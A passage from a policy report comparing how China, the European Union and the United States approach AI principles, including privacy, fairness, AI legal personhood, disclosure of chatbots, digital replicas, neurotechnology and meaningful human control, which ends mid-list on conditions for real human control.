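| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; systems that fail in unusual conditions | Outside audits, model tests, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability, risk assessments, disclosure of information, pilot schemes |

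Some of the moderate grades cover quite different concerns. For example, testers in both the United States and China check AI models for chemical dangers, but for different purposes. American officials and companies want to know whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical weapon than an internet search would. A Chinese state-linked institute classifies hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, and tests whether the model produces forbidden text.

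The American results are also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump cancelled in January 2025. The weak grade for privacy may understate agreement, because the researchers concentrated on documents about AI and acknowledge that they may have missed common ground in China's general data protection law.

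In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a summary published by Oxford's AI governance programme, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) say they excluded topics that either country would find too sensitive or that were linked to existing tensions, but they do not list them. The exclusion was sensible for advising diplomats, but it means the study cannot show how much the two countries agree on compared with how much they dispute. Their advice is also selective, recommending that government talks cover dangerous capabilities and keeping models away from non-state actors, while talks on technical standards be limited to the safety of commercial products.

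Chinese researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University were more optimistic in a January 2024 essay, translated by CSIS as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They argued that American and Chinese principles differ in wording but agree in substance on human control, non-discrimination and human well-being. They suggested that the two governments negotiate a common text, using China's 2023 initiative as the framework. The US government would be unlikely to accept that starting point, though the three principles also appear in American documents.

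### Privacy: the same word in three legal systems

Suppose a woman applies for a job, and the employer's software rejects her after analysing her social media posts.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the employer to have a legal ground for using the posts. If the software decided alone, she can usually demand that a person review the decision. On paper, China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives her similar rights to ask for an explanation and to refuse such an important decision if a machine alone made it. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but if the employer bought a report on her from a background-check company, federal law entitles her to a copy and a chance to correct it. Otherwise her protection depends largely on her state, and California's law gives her much more than most.

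On commercial privacy, China's law is closer to the EU's than US law is, so the democracies do not share a single view of privacy that sets them apart from China.

Her protections change if a security agency collects the same posts. China's privacy law covers state bodies, but they need not inform her if doing so would impede their duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges companies to assist intelligence work, and she has no independent court to turn to. In the United States, the constitution protects her from unreasonable searches. But the Privacy Act of 1974 lets the CIA exempt its records from many of the act's rules, and foreigners abroad have little protection of any kind.

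The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and its AI Act does not cover systems used only for that purpose. Yet in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments may not make telecoms companies store everyone's data, except for a limited time when national security is seriously threatened. Even then, a court or independent body must be able to review the order. All three systems have a security exemption, so a shared promise to respect privacy settles little about surveillance unless governments also agree on who reviews how the exemption is used.

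### Fairness: who must not be treated worse, and by whom?

Suppose the software rejected the woman because it had learned to favour men. All three legal systems forbid an employer to reject her for being a woman. The case is harder if the software ignores sex but favours applicants without career breaks, which excludes more women than men.

EU law treats this as indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify the criterion. American law has had a similar rule, known as disparate impact, since a 1971 Supreme Court case. In April 2025, however, Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so a rejected applicant may have to sue on her own. Three months later he told agencies to buy only politically neutral AI models, and he called efforts to build diversity into their answers a form of bias. An adjustment meant to reduce bias, which the previous administration would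 have welcomed, may therefore now count as bias.

China's rules cover some practices that American and European discrimination law mostly does not. Since 2022, companies there may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, and delivery platforms must protect couriers' rights when software sets their pay and hours. In these rules, fairness means protecting people from powerful companies. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also ban discrimination by ethnicity, belief and sex, but the same article requires providers to uphold "core socialist values".

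Developers also test for fairness in different ways. Siddiqui and colleagues note that laboratories in both countries measure bias in their models, but the Chinese company Baichuan acknowledged that its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China. A Chinese model could pass its tests in China and still be biased against Black American job applicants, for example.

The law allows narrower security exemptions from bans on discrimination than from privacy protections. An American employer may reject someone who cannot get a required security clearance, and the EU's employment directive permits measures necessary for public security in a democratic society. China's ban on ethnic discrimination has no comparable written exception for Xinjiang. But in 2022 the UN human rights office found that discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there, alongside extensive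 surveillance, may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the findings and describes its policies as counter-terrorism. Its conduct in Xinjiang differs from its own law much more than the three powers' laws differ from one another.

### Individual rights or social stability?

Governments also disagree about why AI should be fair or under human control. Most European texts base these principles on individual rights, which the state must respect even when that is inconvenient. Chinese documents more often base them on society's needs, such as order, development and a better standard of living. China's 2023 initiative aims to increase humanity's well-being "on the premise of ensuring social security", meaning public safety, and of respecting human rights and interests.

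The two main UN human rights treaties reflect an older version of this disagreement. China has ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights but has only signed the one on civil and political rights. The United States has done the reverse, so each can accuse the other of ignoring half of human rights. Every EU member has ratified both covenants, and the Human Rights Council cited both in resolution 63/15.

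China uses the language of rights in its own way. The day before the Council adopted 63/15, it adopted a resolution on accessibility for all that China had proposed on behalf of 47 countries. Global Times' *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026) quotes China's ambassador as saying that the resolution asks states to develop technologies such as AI with fairness, inclusiveness, safety and security in mind. In this resolution, a right is a service that a capable state provides. Few governments would object to this view of rights, since it gives no one a new way to challenge them.

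Whether a government puts rights or stability first matters most when two principles conflict. For example, police might want to run face recognition on everyone at a railway station for a year after a bombing. Both kinds of government could truthfully say they had considered privacy, but one that puts rights first would make the police show that nothing less intrusive could protect travellers, while one that puts stability first would make objectors explain why one traveller's privacy should outweigh the safety of thousands.

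### Can states agree on rules without agreeing on reasons?

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that people with deeply different beliefs could support the same political rules for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus in *Political Liberalism* (1993). For example, a Catholic may support religious freedom because they believe God wants faith to be free, while an atheist may support it because they believe the state should not judge religious belief. Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to break it.

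The idea has some history in human rights law. When diplomats drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1947 and 1948, the Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, argued against basing it on God or nature, because many countries did not share those foundations. He also wanted the first article to reflect *ren*, a Confucian virtue of humaneness. It appears in the English text as "conscience", which is an imperfect translation.

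The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that an overlap of this kind shows only that people happen to accept a rule, not that it deserves acceptance. Other critics say that Rawls made agreement too easy by counting only "reasonable" beliefs. Rawls was also writing about citizens of a single democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he turned to relations between states and proposed a much shorter list of rights that well-ordered but undemocratic societies could accept. Critics complained that he had gained wide agreement by leaving out free speech and equal political rights. People who want a short list of AI principles face the same complaint.

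The more practical difficulty is that officials who support the same rule for different reasons can disagree about how to apply it when someone makes a complaint. An official who opposes biased AI because it wrongs individuals will want those individuals to be able to sue. One who opposes it because it causes ethnic tension may prefer to fix the system without publicity.

The major powers hold some of their shared AI principles for their own reasons, not just as concessions to each other. American, Chinese and European bans on discrimination in hiring evidently fall into this group, since they apply at home and no rival is asking for them. Human control over advanced AI is harder to classify. The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "unintended issues of control", as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024).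 Each fears losing control of its own systems, which would be a reason to keep the promise, but also fears falling behind if it does.

Some ethicists hope to find common ground in philosophy. Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt says in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity* (Shao, 2026) that some principles in Western traditions have parallels in Confucian thought, and that he would like to believe there is scope for agreement on them. Confucius, for example, taught that people should not impose on others what they do not want themselves, which is close to the Golden Rule in the Bible. The designer of an AI system could apply this principle by asking whether she would accept the system's decision about herself.

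Confucian ethics starts from people's roles and relationships, though, while liberal ethics starts from the individual. A Confucian might object to a robot carer because it lets children neglect a duty to their parents, even if the parents like the robot, whereas a liberal would mostly ask what the parents want.

Chinese policy also can't be inferred directly from Confucian thought. The governing ideology is Marxist, and Confucian scholars have a long tradition of rebuking rulers. Culture alone doesn't explain why China disassociated itself from the 2023 Human Rights Council resolution led by South Korea, where Confucian influence is also strong.

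### Do people in different countries want different things?

The best-known evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players worldwide tended to prefer saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The study sorted 130 countries with enough players into three broad groups. The preference for the young was much weaker in the group that included China and Japan than in the other two.

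The Moral Machine is weak evidence about policy because its players chose to take part, many were young men, and engineers hardly ever program a car to choose between a grandmother and a child. But it suggests that people can share a principle, such as saving lives, and still disagree about whose lives to put first.

Ge and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents to describe their ideal AI. The Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI, and more important to feel connected to it, than the European Americans did. The African Americans' answers had something in common with both groups'. The surveys were small, and the researchers called the evidence preliminary. If the result holds, the Chinese government's insistence on human control reflects official priorities more than public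 demand.

Much larger samples show broad support for rules. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, with each sample matched to the adult population by age, gender and region. Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, and 43% thought existing laws were adequate. People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI (57%) than those in advanced ones (39%). But people who want regulation may not want the same regulation, and supporting it in a survey requires no sacrifice. The results are evidence against the idea that only Western publics care about governing AI, but the survey did not measure which principles people would give up when two conflict.

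### Objections to the shared principles

Critics often complain that the texts are too vague for anyone to break. *UN*, a commentary by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, called the measures in the American-led resolution a useful menu of options. This was partly praise, but it also means a government can choose none of them without breaking a promise.

In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025), Shany argues that most international documents on AI are either too abstract or too technical, and that the technical ones rarely use the language of human rights. He wants a document between these extremes, a non-binding bill of rights for AI with seven principles on matters such as bias, manipulation and access to a human decision-maker. A year later he welcomed resolution 63/15 but judged that it "falls short in several ways".

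The resolution does seem too general when compared with his own proposal. "Meaningful human oversight" could mean a person who reads each file, or one who approves two hundred refusals in a morning. When a system refuses someone a public benefit, a rule at the middle level might give that person the right to a review within a month by an official who can change the decision. That rule would be specific enough for a lawyer to prove that a government had broken it.

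Defenders of general principles reply that precise law often grows out of them. States adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and took another 18 years to turn it into two treaties. AI principles have influenced law more quickly in one respect, since the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system in words close to the OECD's. This is a fair defence of vague principles as a first step, but it is less convincing when governments have repeated a principle for seven years without making it more precise.

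Another objection, which is partly right, is that human rights language shuts out states that don't share the liberal tradition. China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention, and its officials often treat criticism of their human rights record as interference. But *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (Velez, 2026) reports that Bangladesh led resolution 63/15 with other states of the Global South, which insisted that technical capacity should not be concentrated in a few hands. For these governments, human rights include a claim on rich countries and their companies. China has good reason to support that claim, even if it dislikes other parts of the text.

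Critics of the Chinese approach have the opposite worry, that governments will use stability to excuse repression. A government can call almost any protest a threat to order and then use AI to find the protesters. Velez notes that China, Russia and others try to replace scrutiny of abuses with technical cooperation, which the International Commission of Jurists, a group of judges and lawyers, rejects. Chinese officials can correctly answer that stability has real value and that Western governments also limit rights in the name of security. But stability doesn't require preventing people from challenging their surveillance before an independent judge, and neither point justifies doing so.

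The rights texts do little to address surveillance either. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* finds significant gaps on military and surveillance uses in the UN's approach and the EU's AI Act. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups regret that resolution 63/15 does not sufficiently address surveillance or the freedom to assemble. UNESCO's members agreed to stronger language on mass surveillance in 2021 than the Human Rights Council did in 2026.

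Trump's rejection of global AI rules at the APEC summit raises a separate doubt about whether shared principles can lead to practical cooperation. EconoTimes reports that he also said at the summit that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards. These statements are not enough to conclude that China now supports common principles and the United States does not.

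But a government can oppose global regulation and still accept voluntary principles. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration at the same summit where its delegation rejected global governance of AI. China risks little by calling for global rules while the United States is certain to block them. The G20 summit in Miami this month is a small test of both positions, because the leaders could reaffirm the 2019 principles, which Trump endorsed in his first term, without creating any new rules.

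## Could states agree on what is human and what is a machine?

China, the European Union and the United States could probably agree on a narrow rule against machines that pass for people. They are much further from agreeing on what makes someone human, but few practical rules depend on such a definition.

Calls to define human identity often treat four separate questions as one. Can an AI system be a legal person? Do people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine? Who may copy a person's face, voice or manner? Do devices that read or alter the brain threaten the self? A government can answer any one without settling the others. The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026.

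| Question | China | European Union | US federal law | US states | International texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a legal person | No; the Civil Code recognises only people and organisations | No | No general statute; an author or inventor must be human | Four states rule it out | UNESCO (2021) advises against it |
| Notice that a machine is involved | Labels on AI content; extra rules for AI companions | Article 50 of the AI Act | No general duty, but a ban on deceiving consumers | Several require notice, mostly for companion chatbots | The Council of Europe's convention asks for notice where appropriate |
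| Copies of a face or voice | Civil Code protects both | Data protection law, labels on deepfakes, national laws | Ban on publishing intimate fakes without consent | Some let people sue over copies | No dedicated treaty |
| Devices that read or alter the brain | Research ethics guidelines | Right to mental integrity; rules on devices and data | Safety approval for medical implants | A few protect brain data | UNESCO (2025) recommendation |

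### Can an AI system be a person in law?

Legal personality has never belonged only to humans. A company can own a building, sue a supplier and pay a fine, though it has no body or feelings. An AI system would therefore not need to resemble a human to become a legal person. Lawmakers would only have to decide it was useful for the system to own property and be held legally responsible for its acts in its own name.

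The European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study the idea that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. This was the last of six options, which also included compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The same text placed responsibility, for the time being, on "a human and not a robot". The resolution passed by a large majority, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

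The European Parliament's proposal to give robots legal personality was not adopted. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, arguing that it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. The European Commission left it out of the AI strategy it published that spring, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act places its duties on the people and organisations that make or use a system.

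Chinese and American courts have reached similar results in intellectual property cases. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court gave the copyright in an AI-generated picture to the man who wrote the prompts, reasoning that the model could not be an author. US federal appeals courts ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human and in 2025 that an author must be too. But the American judges were interpreting patent and copyright statutes, and did not decide whether AI could be a person for other purposes.

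The main international text on the question is a clause in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, quoted by the news agency IPS. Under it, states writing AI laws should "take into account" that responsibility must always lie with "natural or legal persons" and that AI systems should not receive legal personality. IPS takes the phrase to mean humans, but a legal person can also be a company, so the clause keeps responsibility away from machines without guaranteeing that any individual will be held responsible.

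Lawmakers in several American states want to permanently rule out legal personhood for AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve states where such bills have been introduced since 2022, and four that have passed them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Supporters of the early bills mainly opposed legal rights for nature and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought. A bill in Washington state followed a vote in the city of Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights. The bill listed AI, astronomical objects and the weather among the things that could never have legal status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

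Newer bills are about AI itself. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and stop them from serving as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* (2026). Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March for a bill on AI personhood. The bill evidently stalled, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the few AI rules the state adopted. The idea also appeals to some Democrats. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky, wants to stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

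Tennessee's experience is the most useful for diplomats. The original bill, summarised in LegiList's *SB 837*, excluded machines from personhood and defined a human being as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, starting at fertilisation. The Senate removed the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" and kept only the exclusion of machines. That version became law on 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. If legislators in a single conservative state found it easier to exclude machines than to define a person, 193 governments probably would too.

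The four laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights in those states. AI Frontiers argues that the laws mainly stop judges, who can develop the law case by case, from recognising an AI system as a person.

### When must people know that they are dealing with a machine?

China has the most detailed rules. Since September 2025, companies there have had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's data that identifies the service it came from. The hidden label helps investigators trace a fake to its source, but it could also help censors find the source of material they object to, such as jokes. Separate rules, in force since 2023, require a clear label on chat services that imitate people.

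China's rules for AI companions, adopted in April, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in interim measures* (2026). Article 2 covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to sustain an emotional exchange with users. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that providers must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Providers that break the rules are liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

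Under Chinese regulators' draft of December 2025, providers would have had to tell users at login and every two hours that they were using AI, according to Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*. They would also have had to remind anyone who showed signs of addiction, as GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025) reported. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected companies to meet the labelling part of the new rules with the standard they already use for other AI content.

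In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. If a system talks to people, the company that makes it must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The makers of image, sound, video and text generators must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, though lawmakers gave generators already on the market a few extra months to comply. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one, though the duty is lighter for art and satire. Police can use undercover systems to investigate crimes if the law authorises it.

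The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that deceives consumers, and a chatbot that falsely claims to be human may count as deception if the claim affects what customers do. Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide that they are automated in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026, it has also required companion chatbots to identify themselves when a reasonable user might be fooled. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills in six other states, which typically require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. All but one exclude chatbots built into another service.

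New York's latest law, signed on 28 October, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars chatbots that pretend to be human with children, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state's attorney general can sue, and that the penalties could include shutting a chatbot down and destroying its data. President Trump might resist such laws. In December 2025 he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*.

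Notifying people that they are dealing with a machine is a modest remedy. A lonely teenager may know that her companion is software and still prefer it to her friends. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, an American campaign group, fears that the state bills would let legislators "feel like they did their job" while children remain unprotected. Notice works better against fraud, because the victim would hang up if he knew that the voice on the phone was not his grandson's.

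### Who may copy a person's face, voice or manner?

Laws on digital replicas, meaning realistic AI copies of real people, focus mainly on consent, because labeling a recording as fake informs the audience but does not help a singer who never agreed to advertise the product.

China's Civil Code forbids using information technology to forge someone's likeness and gives the voice similar protection. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) after companies used her recordings to build an AI voice without her permission. The government has also drafted rules for "digital humans", which it defines as virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour (Li, *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, 2026). Companies would have to respect people's personality rights when they use sensitive data to model them (MLex, *China proposes rules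 for digital virtual-human services*, 2026). The consultation closed on 6 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services*, 2026), and the rules were still in draft in early July.

The EU has no single law on replicas. Its data protection law covers recordings of an identifiable person's face or voice, and member states add their own rights. A 2024 directive gives them until June 2027 to make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. In 2025 Denmark's government proposed going further by giving everyone a right over imitations of their body, face and voice.

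In the United States, protection of a person's voice and likeness depends heavily on the state. In Tennessee, people can sue anyone who makes their voice or likeness available without permission, or who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies, according to the law firm Orrick. Ohio has banned unauthorised AI copies in advertising and intimate images since late March 2026. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would create a national right over one's voice and likeness.

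A person's manner is harder to protect, because people have always copied each other's gestures and turns of phrase. In 1992, an American court came close to protecting it when it allowed Vanna White, the hostess of a game show, to sue Samsung over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown turning letters on a game-show board. The robot had neither her face nor her voice. A company that trains a chatbot on a former employee's emails might raise the same problem, but few laws address it directly.

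Political differences would also make it hard to agree on a broad international right over one's likeness. American negotiators would insist on an exception for mocking politicians, which the US constitution protects and Chinese censors often do not allow. Sexual fakes and impersonation for fraud are easier to agree on, since none of the three governments defends either.

### Does technology that reads or alters the brain threaten the self?

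Neurotechnology includes implants that let paralysed people move a cursor, electrodes that reduce Parkinson's tremors, and headbands that measure attention. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. They agreed that people should give informed consent and keep their mental privacy, advised against using the technology on children except for treatment, and warned against using it to monitor workers. The United States, which is now leaving UNESCO, was still a member at the time.

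Existing laws cover parts of this. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental as well as physical integrity, and the AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration must approve implants before doctors can use them routinely, while Colorado and California have brought brain data under their privacy laws. China's 2024 guidelines for research on brain–computer interfaces put treatment first and require informed consent, but are not a statute. Chile, a smaller state that moved early, amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered an American company to delete data it had collected from a former senator's headset.

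These rules protect the brain without defining the self, and one medical case suggests that this may be enough. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator allowed him to move but made him manic. With the device off, he was lucid but bedridden. The doctors turned it off and asked him what he wanted, and he chose to live with it on, in a psychiatric hospital. They mainly needed to know when he was fit to decide, rather than which man was the real one.

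### Where is a common rule nearest?

All three powers already accept the following, at least in part:

- An AI system has no legal personality of its own, so a person or organisation remains answerable for it.
- A business may not deceive its customers, which can include passing off a machine as a human.
- People should not publish sexual fakes of others without consent, though not every EU country has to make this a crime yet.
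- Doctors need a patient's consent before they put a device in the patient's brain.

Of these, the rule against passing off machines as human is probably the best candidate for a new agreement. A clause on personality would be easy to sign but change almost nothing. Sexual fakes are mostly a matter for domestic police, and brain implants do not yet reach many people. Chatbots cross borders every day, and companies in both the United States and China sell them abroad.

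The narrowest clause that all three could sign might read:

*Each government will ensure, under its own law, that no business lets a machine tell a customer who sincerely asks that it is a human being.*

"Under its own law" accommodates the United States, which opposes global rules but could enforce this one through the Federal Trade Commission. "Business" leaves out police and intelligence services, which none of the three governments would agree to restrict. "Sincerely" allows a chatbot to play a human suspect in a detective story if a user asks for one. "Machine" keeps the White House and Beijing from arguing again about whether to call the technology super intelligence.

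The clause has large gaps. It does not require a company to identify its chatbot unprompted, as the EU does, and it leaves governments free to run fake accounts abroad. It also largely repeats the signatories' existing laws, but many other countries have no such rule and could copy a text that Washington, Beijing and Brussels had all accepted. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because a journalist in Nairobi could ask an American or Chinese chatbot whether it is a machine.

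### Should governments define human dignity first?

In *Genesis* (2024), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and two former technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, argue that people must define human dignity while they can still shape AI. Developers need to know what dignity is if they are to build systems that respect it. The book ties dignity to creatures who are born vulnerable and mortal and who can choose good over evil, which would exclude a machine that was never born and cannot die.

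Ehrett (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that because law develops by analogy, courts could extend to AI some of the rights they have given business corporations. In a report for the Institute for Family Studies, an American conservative think tank, he traces the older understanding of rights to the belief that humans are created beings. People who share his worry about AI rights have a reason to settle what is special about humans before a test case reaches the courts.

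Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. But he also said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that institutions are needed to put them into practice, a view that seems closer to the diplomats' position than to that of *Genesis*.

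Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan starts from the relationship between people and machines. In an interview translated by Pekingnology, he said that people often describe AI as a partner, so humans are not its masters and it must never become their master. His interviewer pointed out that a partner sounds like an agent in its own right. Xue agreed that this was likely to be contentious and said that humanity must keep ultimate control. The two ideas do not fit together easily, since one partner does not usually have ultimate control over the other. Still, his view has a practical advantage for negotiators, because a government can promise to keep control of AI without saying what a human essentially is.

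Ministers, scientists and religious leaders discussed what it means to be human at the United Nations this autumn, during the General Assembly's session. The meeting was the last in a series, after others in Cairo, Mexico City, Xi'an and Rome. The United Nations' *What does it mean to be human* (2026) reports that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, warned against "an increase in means without a growth in humanity". David Sengeh, Sierra Leone's chief minister, asked participants whose experiences and cultures should shape the rules. The participants produced a report of insights and questions, which is probably as much as such a meeting could agree on.

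### Would a definition leave some people out?

The most serious objection to defining the human is that every list of special abilities excludes somebody. If dignity depends on reason, a newborn has less dignity than an adult, and a person with advanced dementia may be losing theirs. The definition in *Genesis* has this problem if it means that each individual must be able to choose good over evil. Its defenders can reply that it describes the kind of creature humans are, and that a baby belongs to that kind.

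A biological definition avoids tests of ability but raises the question of whether embryos are people. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the California Law Review, notes that the US states that deny AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people. It asks how legislators can grant personhood to an embryo because of what it may become but refuse it to AI, which some people expect to develop human characteristics. An opponent of abortion would answer that an embryo is already human and an AI system is not, but governments that disagree about abortion could not all sign a treaty containing that answer.

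States already have a way around the question of what is human. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that all human beings "are born free and equal in dignity and rights". Its next sentence describes them as endowed with reason and conscience, but does not make dignity depend on either. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation likewise affirms the equal worth of every human regardless of age or disability. Neither text says where that dignity comes from, which leaves room for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

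Many lawyers would say that law needs rules on conduct, not a theory of human nature. A judge can punish a company whose chatbot posed as a doctor without deciding whether the chatbot understands medicine. The disclosure rules in all three powers work this way. Supporters of a definition can fairly reply that rules on conduct still depend on judgements about who deserves protection. Legislators writing a law on replicas of the dead, for example, have to decide whether a dead person has dignity of their own or whether only the family's feelings need protection. But legislators can settle such cases one at a time, and those who disagree about one can still agree on another.

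### What if some AI systems come to have interests?

A permanent ban on AI personhood may turn out to be wrong. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. It adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The survey measures opinion, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness. But if there is even a small chance that future systems could suffer, it seems unwise to pass laws now that forbid anyone to take this into account.

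There is also a practical argument for giving AI systems some legal status. As AI Frontiers explains, the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced systems would have something to lose by breaking the law if they could own property and make contracts. The systems would not need to be conscious, since companies respond to fines without feeling anything. However, the evidence is thin, because nobody has shown that fines would change an AI system's behaviour the way they change a company's.

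Supporters of the bans worry more about people. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and a company would benefit if the party held responsible were a program with no money. AI Frontiers, which opposes broad bans, accepts that systems with property rights could accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. It also notes that companies can copy software, so if AI systems could vote, one company could create a very large number of voters.

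Some supporters have religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, believes that only humans bear God's image and has said that a talking donkey would still not be human. Two academics who replied to him in News From The States' *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future* agreed that the donkey would not be human, but objected that his bill would also decide whether beings made of metal and silicon can have feelings. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* makes the same objection and adds that declaring AI a non-person will probably not stop a child from becoming attached to ChatGPT.

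The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the law can protect something without giving it legal personality. In most countries a dog cannot own property or sue, but cruelty to it is a crime. Legislators could deny AI systems legal personality today and still protect them later if the evidence changed. Tennessee's short law leaves that possibility open, whereas Ohio's bill would declare the systems incapable of feeling, which would remove the usual reason for protecting them.

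The Regulatory Review suggests that a ban should expire after a set period, such as ten years, unless legislators renew it. It also points to Britain, where a standing committee advises on animal sentience as the science develops. An international clause could borrow from both by requiring that a person or organisation always answer for what an AI system does, leaving open whether such a system could ever feel, and committing governments to review the evidence after ten years.

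## When is a human really in control of a decision?

US and Chinese officials both want people to stay in control of AI, but neither government has published a test of whether a person really controls a decision. Researchers in aviation, medicine and public administration have studied the problem for decades, and have often found that people working with a machine catch fewer of its mistakes than lawmakers expect.

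### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe three arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" from information to action. For example, a bank might use AI to spot stolen cards. With a human in the loop, the system recommends blocking a card, and nothing happens until an employee approves. With a human on the loop, the system blocks cards itself while an employee watches and can reverse a block. With the human out of the loop, the system blocks cards and no employee looks at the decision, unless perhaps a customer complains.

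These terms describe a person's place in the process, which is a poor guide to how much she can control. An employee in the loop who approves a card block every five seconds decides almost nothing. An employee on the loop who reads every block within the hour and can undo it has a good deal of control, because an hour without a card does little lasting harm. But reviewing decisions afterwards would be useless for one that nobody can undo, such as switching off life support.

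Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give several reasons why a person can be present without being in control. She may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process. She may lack information or options, as when her job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they take from earlier work on weapons. Or she may have all the controls she needs but not understand what the system can and cannot do.

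### Five conditions for real control

Suppose a city uses software to recommend whether each household should keep its housing benefit, and an official must approve every recommendation. To be in control, she needs:

- information, meaning the evidence behind the recommendation and not just a risk score of 87 out of 100;
- time to read that evidence and, in doubtful cases, to telephone the family;
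- competence, both in the benefit rules and in the ways this software tends to go wrong;
- authority to refuse, without a supervisor's signature or a mark against her productivity;
- a working means to stop, so that if the software starts flagging everyone who has recently moved house, she can halt the whole batch.

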